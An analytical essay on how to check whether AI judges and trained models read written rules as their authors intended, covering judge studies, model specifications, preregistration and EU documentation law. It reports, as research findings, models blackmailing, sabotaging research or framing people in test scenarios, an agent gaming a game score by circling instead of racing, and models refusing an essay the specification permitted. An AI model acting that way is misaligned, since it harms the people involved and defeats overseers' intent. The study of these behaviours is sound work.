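Judges are consistent if they agree with one another, and faithful if their verdicts match what the authors meant. For example, an author might write the rule "Keep the user's files tidy" and note before the release that deleting old drafts would break it. Five judges consider the assistant that deleted eleven thesis drafts, and three call it a violation. The company then changes the rule to "No folder may hold more than ten files", and all five judges decide that the assistant complied. The entropy of their verdicts falls from 0.97 to zero, but the share who agree with the author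 also falls, from 60 percent to zero.

He and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting rules for consistency doesn't guarantee a match with the rule-maker's intent. Their data couldn't show such a match because they had no verdicts from the people who wrote the constitution. Testing for one would require the writers' verdicts on particular cases, made before they saw what the models did. The seven people who compared the rewrites judged whether two texts meant the same thing, not what Anthropic had meant by the first, so their judgments can't replace the writers' verdicts.

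Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, doubt that agreement is always a good goal. They argue that models disagree about what "benefiting humanity" means because the phrase has several reasonable meanings, and that unanimity among judges might be more troubling because it would create a false consensus. Their main concern is who gets to settle what contested words mean, but the argument also matters for reconstruction. If a specification's authors never settled what counts as benefiting humanity, a unanimous panel would attribute to them a view they didn't hold. The argument is weaker where they defined a word or gave examples, because disagreement then suggests that some of the judges are wrong.

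### One rule at a time or all together

A single judge can also contradict itself. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, had six newer models judge 500 conversations against a simplified list of 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, first one rule at a time and then all together. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 decided that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it considered that rule alone, but found no violation when it considered all 57.

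When the list had two rules, a judge's overall verdict contradicted its separate verdicts in roughly 10 to 30 percent of conversations. With all 57 rules, it did so in 40 to 80 percent. Some of this increase occurs because more rules give a judge more chances to err. A judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of acceptable answers under each rule would flag about 44 percent of them under at least one of 57 rules, if its errors were independent. But random errors don't explain why the judges became more lenient when they saw the full list. The rate of violations they found changed significantly for 65 to 79 percent of the rules, depending on the judge, and it almost always fell.

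OpenAI's authors could have intended either reading. Lawyers interpret each part of a statute in light of the rest, and the authors may have expected models to do the same. Or they may have meant the rule on regulated advice to apply fully whatever else was on the list. Liao and colleagues trained one judge to make its overall verdicts match its separate ones, which reduced the share of conversations with contradictions from 71 to 38 percent. They note that training it to make the separate verdicts match the overall ones would be equally valid. Either kind of training would make the judge more consistent, but where the two readings conflict, at most one of the readings can be what the authors meant.

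### When rules conflict

Written rules are hardest to apply when they conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used AI models to write more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by half, with no caveats. Twelve leading models answered the requests. One of them, Claude 4 Opus, also wrote a scoring guide for each request, which the researchers used to rate every answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each value. The models disagreed substantially, as measured by the standard deviation of these scores, on more than 70,000 requests.

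They then had three models grade five OpenAI models' answers against the Model Spec and took the majority verdict. All five models failed on 0.7 percent of the requests where they gave similar answers, and on 9.7 percent of those where their answers differed most. Zhang and colleagues take such failures as a sign of problems in the Spec, such as principles that no answer can satisfy together. This is plausible when five different answers all fail, but OpenAI may also have trained its models poorly for those requests.

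The three graders were Claude 4 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the five models under test. On average, any two of them agreed about 72 percent of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because graders who each flag about 40 percent of answers, as these did on average, would agree 52 percent of the time by chance (0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52). A measure called Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

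(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers checked disagreements between the graders and concluded that most came from different interpretations rather than oversights. For example, a chatbot gave a parent the homeschool science curriculum they had asked for, without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that omitting well-established theories broke the Spec's requirement of factual accuracy. Only the Spec's authors could say which reading they meant, and they may not have considered the question.

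The five OpenAI models sometimes agreed with each other but still departed from the Spec. All of them refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers say this broke the Spec's instruction to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. They also cite the Spec's example of a request for a tobacco company's business plan, which a model should write without raising moral concerns. That example is better evidence of the authors' intent than five matching refusals, because it shows how the authors wanted a similar case handled. But it doesn't settle the vaccine case, since a model can write a tobacco company's business plan without making false medical claims.

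### Checking a grader against people

OpenAI has come closer to testing whether models read rules as intended. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that test 225 points in the Model Spec. In one of them, a developer has told a chatbot to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. Under the short rubric for this conversation, only a single haiku complies. GPT-5 Thinking receives the Spec, the conversation and the rubric, and scores the answer five times from 1 to 7. A median of 6 or 7 counts as a pass. By this measure, GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent.

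To check the grading, the team wrote hypothetical answers, and people labeled them as compliant or not. When a model's grade differed from the label, the team reviewed the case to decide whether the rubric, the model or the person was wrong. This check is more useful than comparing models with one another, because it tests their grades against human judgments of particular cases.

Guo and Wolfe don't report how often the model's grades differed from the human labels, or whether the people who labeled the answers had written the relevant parts of the Spec. Correcting labels makes sense if the aim is to build a good test. But the grader's explanation may persuade a reviewer, and the corrected label no longer shows what the person first thought. If OpenAI kept the original labels, it could measure how often people changed their verdicts after seeing the model's.

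The rubrics also supply some of the interpretation. Guo and Wolfe write that the Spec should be enough in theory, but they found that rubrics made the grading more accurate. When a grader does well with a rubric, this shows that it can apply a reading someone has given it, but not that it would find that reading in the Spec. The team could test this by running the grader without rubrics, but leaves further discussion of that use to future work. Models such as GPT-5 also helped write the rubrics, and although researchers reviewed each one, they may have approved readings they wouldn't have reached on their own.

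### Giving models the reasons

Another way to improve a model's reading is to explain what the rules are for. When Anthropic announced a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it described the previous one as a list of standalone principles. The company now thinks models need to understand "why we want them to behave in certain ways" to apply broad principles in new situations. It also hopes the document will help people tell which of Claude's behaviors are intended. Since AI rules rarely come with drafting records like those of a legislature, a published explanation is valuable evidence of intent. But Frazier (2026) points out in *Interpreting Claude's Constitution* that the document offers no explicit way to resolve conflicts between its values, and that the model, rather than a court, interprets it.

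In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on reasons improves behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15 percent. When the examples also included the assistant's reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of examples, in which the assistant advised users on their ethical dilemmas, worked just as well even though these examples were quite different from the test scenarios.

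The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of reasons, because the better examples may have differed in other ways too. The researchers produced them by giving the model extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. Blackmail is also an easy case to interpret, since Anthropic's staff would surely have said beforehand that Claude shouldn't do it. The experiment therefore tests whether a model acts on a clear intention, not whether it reads an ambiguous passage as the authors would.

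The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, which cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in another test. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to answer open questions about values better and to blackmail less often, so they had apparently done more than memorize it. But they still answered differently when asked what "Claude" believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the research, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in these tests, but says the company's audits can't yet rule out catastrophic behavior in other situations.

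Claude wrote much of the training material. For the advice examples, the most important step was having Claude Sonnet 4 compare each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite it to fit. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved 19 percent of the time instead of about 1 percent. The trained model was therefore learning from Claude Sonnet 4's reading of the constitution. If Claude Sonnet 4 misunderstood a passage, its rewritten answers could have taught the trained model the same mistake, along with a persuasive reason for it. To find such mistakes, the constitution's authors could judge a sample of the dilemmas before reading Claude's answers.

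## What can designers record in advance to make intent checkable?

If designers judge how a rule applies to hard cases before they read a model's answers, they create evidence that hindsight can't distort. Scientists use a more developed version of this precaution, called preregistration. Before they see their data, they file their predictions and planned analyses in an archive that dates the file and keeps it unchanged.

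They do this partly to prevent "hypothesizing after the results are known", or HARKing. A psychologist who finds an unexpected pattern in her data can make up a hypothesis that explains it, then report the pattern as if she had predicted it. *How to Crack Pre-registration* (Yamada, 2018) describes this as a way to fabricate favorable hypotheses. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* notes that hindsight bias can also cause it, so it doesn't require dishonesty. Either way, readers will trust the finding too much, because a pattern found only by searching the data is more likely to be a coincidence than one predicted in advance.

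### Do scientists keep to their plans?

Many researchers who file a study plan depart from it, and most of those don't fully disclose the changes. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 preregistered studies from *Psychological Science* with their plans. Two followed their plans in every respect checked, and one disclosed all its departures. The other 24 each had at least one departure that they didn't fully disclose, most often in the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding data.

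Some departures were probably harmless, since the researchers counted even one child more than a planned sample of 80 as a departure (which that study did disclose). But they also gave authors the benefit of the doubt when a plan was too vague to compare with the article. They had already set aside 11 plans, seven because they lacked basic details and four because it was unclear where to find the final version. An AI team could easily make the same two mistakes.

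Larger comparisons have found similar problems. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* examined 459 preregistrations and found that 52 percent of the studies left out a planned hypothesis, 57 percent added one, and 18 percent changed the direction of a prediction. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports on a review of brain-recording research in which only 15 of 92 published studies fully matched their plans. Peter Clayson, who led the review, thinks researchers who are short of time don't bother to report small changes, and he doesn't suspect fraud.

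Few people check preregistrations, either. *The Uptake of Preregistration* cites a study of 201 preregistered articles in which only 18 percent of reviewers or editors mentioned the preregistration. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones and found that the preregistered ones did not have a lower share of positive results. We would expect a lower share if filing a plan stopped researchers from presenting chance patterns as predictions.

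Departing from a plan can be sensible, such as when the data are unsuitable for the planned test. *Best Laid Plans* argues that a plan remains valuable as long as researchers document their departures from it. Even when researchers don't disclose a departure, the original plan is still evidence of what they first intended, and Claesen and colleagues could find undisclosed departures only by reading the original plans. Similarly, a design team's record still shows what the team first thought, even if the team later ignores it.

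### What an AI team could file

An AI team could file a record before it trains a model or deploys a new prompt. The record should state the purpose of the specification, including any commercial purpose, such as getting people to use the product more often.

It should also include predictions of what the system will do, with probabilities. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* notes that a preregistered claim is worth more the more specific and falsifiable it is. "The agent should race well" fits almost any result, so a more useful prediction would be "there is a 90 percent chance that it finishes most of its races." A single surprise doesn't prove such an estimate wrong, but a team that records many estimates can check them against the results. If failures the team considered 10 percent likely happen 40 percent of the time, the team is overconfident. To measure directly how well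 AI designers remember their expectations, researchers could also ask them to recall their estimates a year later and compare the answers with the record.

The team should list the cases it has considered. Each designer should also judge some hard examples separately before the team discusses them, and those examples can later serve as anchor cases. The team should list the problems it noticed but decided not to address, because otherwise nobody can tell a deliberate gap from an oversight. Anyone who disagrees should write down the objection in their own words and say how likely they think the problem is.

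Claesen and colleagues looked for plans that were public, permanent, time-stamped and held by a third party. A company that doesn't want to publish its doubts about an unreleased product could keep the record private and publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The record should also mention any trial runs the team has already seen, since a prediction means little if the team knew the result when making it.

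### A record for the boat

Suppose OpenAI's designers had filed the following record before training an agent to play CoastRunners. The entries are invented, and the real designers may have thought something different.

| Entry | What the team filed |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To measure how well our agents learn to race. A high score matters only as a sign of good racing. |
| Reward | The game's own score, because our platform already reads it. We rejected a reward for progress around the course, which would need separate code for every game. |
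| Prediction | If the agent outscores the average human player, there is a 90 percent chance that it also finishes most of its races. |
| Cases considered | An agent that never learns to steer; an agent that slows down to hit more targets; an agent that scores well without finishing. |
| Judgments | Wins but hits few targets: success. Hits every target but comes last: partial success. Scores well but never finishes: failure. |
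| Known omissions | We haven't checked whether targets reappear. Nothing penalizes collisions. |
| Dissent | One of us puts the chance of finishing at 60 percent, because the score doesn't reward it. |
| Earlier runs | None on this game. |

After the boat has circled the lagoon, people might make several claims about what the team had meant.

| Later claim | Status, given the record |
|---|---|
| "We wanted it to finish the race." | Confirmed by the purpose and the last judgment |
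| "We expected a high scorer to finish." | Confirmed for the team as a whole, with some doubt |
| "We chose the score to encourage finishing." | Refuted, since the team chose it for convenience |
| "Nobody had any doubts about the score." | Refuted by the dissent |
| "We meant to penalize collisions." | Refuted by the known omissions |
| "Somebody foresaw the circling." | Left open |
| "A boat that makes a detour through the lagoon and wins has failed." | Left open |

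The dissenter had a general doubt about the score but didn't foresee what the agent would do in the lagoon. Her estimate shows she still thought the agent would probably finish, so her objection was milder than it might look after the failure. We can't tell from the record whether the team should have listened to her, which depends partly on the resources the rejected reward would have required.

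The claim about the detour is harder to settle. The team wanted a high score only as a sign of good racing, and a boat that wins has raced well, so by their stated purpose the run looks like a success. But they might also have cared how the boat won, and they could have recorded a judgment on that only if they had thought of it.

The entry about the rejected reward would also help someone using inverse reward design, because it shows what else the designers could have written and why they didn't.

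### The Model Spec as a record

OpenAI's Model Spec already does part of this. According to OpenAI's March 2026 explanation of how it writes the document, anyone at the company can comment or propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and people from many departments approve the final version. Most of the Model Spec's worked examples pair an answer that follows a rule with one that breaks it, often for a request near the limit of what the rule allows.

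OpenAI has found that its staff can often reach consensus, especially when they have to write down the tradeoffs precisely. This makes the examples in its Model Spec good evidence of a shared intention, because people who have approved a particular answer have agreed on more than a phrase such as "be honest". In February 2025, OpenAI put the document's source on GitHub, which stores dated versions of files, so the public can see how the text has changed. It also published prompts for testing whether models follow the document.

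The company calls it a "serious bug" when training teaches a model to behave inconsistently with the Spec, but it may respond by changing either the model or the Spec. If it changes the Spec, only the previous version shows what the company had asked for before it found the inconsistency.

Dates can also be misleading, because OpenAI usually tries to describe behavior zero to three months ahead of its current models. A model may break a new rule only because its training doesn't yet reflect that rule.

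The Spec also summarizes other work. OpenAI says much of the writing involves translating existing work on behavior and safety into something simpler and more consistent. That work probably contains more of the reasons, doubts and rejected alternatives than the public text does. OpenAI gave this account before it reorganized the Spec in October 2026, and the process may have changed since.

He et al. criticize Constitutional AI for producing no equivalent of legislative history. They describe its original constitution as an ad hoc list that developers chose for research.

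In an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 American adults proposed more than 1,100 statements for an AI constitution and cast over 38,000 votes on them. The votes show which statements people supported, but not how they understood them. The organizers then reworded the successful statements to suit the training method, so even a voter with a clear intention might not have recognized it in the final rule.

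OpenAI and Anthropic now publish more of the reasons behind their specifications, but these explanations mostly justify the final text and include little of the earlier drafts and objections.

### Reward Reports and European law

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard form for documenting what an AI system optimizes. Its six sections cover basic details, the intent of the optimization, the people and institutions affected, the implementation, the evaluation, and plans for maintenance. Under intent, designers explain the system's goal, why they chose each measure in the reward, and which other measures they will monitor without rewarding. They also describe known cases of reward hacking in similar systems and how their own system avoids them.

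For CoastRunners, these questions would have prompted the designers to say why they chose the score and whether they also monitored how often the agent finished the race. But the form has no questions about probabilities or dissent.

An earlier proposal, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), presented Reward Reports as documentation that designers write beforehand. Gilbert and colleagues want living documents that remove the distinction between specifying a system in advance and evaluating it afterwards. Someone trying to recover the original intent needs that distinction, although removing it makes sense for managing a system that keeps changing. The report form includes a changelog for recording each update and its reason, which preserves the distinction if the team also keeps the old versions.

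The main example has a similar weakness. It is a report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, based on public documents and correspondence with the chatbot's designers. Anything the designers said after the release was already partly a reconstruction.

The European Union's AI Act will require some documentation for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications. Under *Annex IV*, companies must record the "key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", what the system is designed to optimize for, and its expected output. They must also describe foreseeable unintended outcomes and supply test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

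The duty does not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* set the starting date at December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

The timing of the documents also limits their value as evidence. The European Commission's text of *Article 11* requires a company to prepare them before putting the system on the market, but not before training it, so the designers may see the strange behavior first and adjust their account. The company must also keep the documents up to date, which could erase the original reasons. Annex IV requires a description of relevant changes but doesn't expressly require the company to include superseded explanations. The signed test reports may be better evidence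 than the stated rationale.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules. Their developers must also document key design choices and the reasons for them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The rules have covered new models since August 2025, with enforcement starting a year later, according to the same site's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

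Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice also agree to describe how they intend their riskiest models to behave. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) argues that the wording presupposes that such intentions exist, so a company can't reply that it has none. This could encourage companies to invent positions on questions they have never discussed. An admission that the company hasn't decided would be more useful for recovering intent than an invented policy.

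Chan also suggests how regulators could notice intentions missing from a specification. If a company tests its models for sycophancy but its specification doesn't mention sycophancy, the company presumably still wants to avoid it, and regulators could ask whether the omission was deliberate.

### What the records would cost

People who expect investigators to read a record will write it with those readers in mind. *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* warns that if preregistration becomes a goal in itself, some scientists will file plans after they know the results, and that this fraud will be easy to hide. Design teams could likewise record their intent after seeing how the system behaves, or plant flattering statements in the record as lawmakers do.

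Some entries are harder to fake than others. An investigator can check the training logs to see whether the team had already run the system when it filed its predictions. If a team habitually understates the risk of failure, its estimates will look too low once enough failures have happened. But anyone can write down a noble purpose, so an investigator should give that entry less weight unless the team's predictions and judgments fit it.

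Recording everything would also take too much time, which is one reason earlier attempts to capture design rationale failed. Chan counts more than 30 principles in OpenAI's Model Spec and more than 800 possible conflicts between pairs of them. That second figure looks high, because 30 principles make only 435 pairs, but few teams would want to write about even 435. Chan argues that the Code requires companies to address only the conflicts that could significantly affect serious risks. A design team could be similarly selective, writing a page before an important training run and nothing for a minor change to a prompt. The boat's record is about as long as an email. Such a record would also help the team that wrote it find out whether a failure came from the wording, the training or the team's own judgment.

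Liability is a more serious obstacle. If a designer writes that there is a 10 percent chance of serious harm and the company launches anyway, her estimate could help anyone who later sues, and a jury may judge the decision too harshly in hindsight. Company lawyers may therefore tell designers to avoid specifics or write nothing at all.

A company that keeps no formal record can still be hurt by its employees' messages. Facebook's employees left damaging messages about emoji reactions even though they had filed no predictions, and a document explaining why the company accepted the risk might have looked better than a colleague's "It's possible." A record can also protect a careful designer by showing that she considered a danger and had good reasons to think it small. These arguments won't persuade a company that knows its reasons are bad, so voluntary records will tend to be missing where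 investigators most need them. Legal duties are a better answer. Under the July 2026 regulation, the EU's AI Office can order companies it supervises to keep relevant documents and can fine them for giving it misleading information.

No record can cover a case that nobody foresaw. OpenAI accepts this, comparing the Model Spec to a constitution that needs later rulings to deal with unexpected cases. But a list of the cases a team considered can still help, because a case's absence from the list supports a designer's claim that the team never thought of it. The absence isn't proof, since someone might have thought of the case without writing it down.

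The team can then stop searching for an old intention and make a new decision. If the boat's designers decide that a detour through the lagoon is fine as long as the boat wins, they should add that decision to the record with its date and leave the original entries unchanged.
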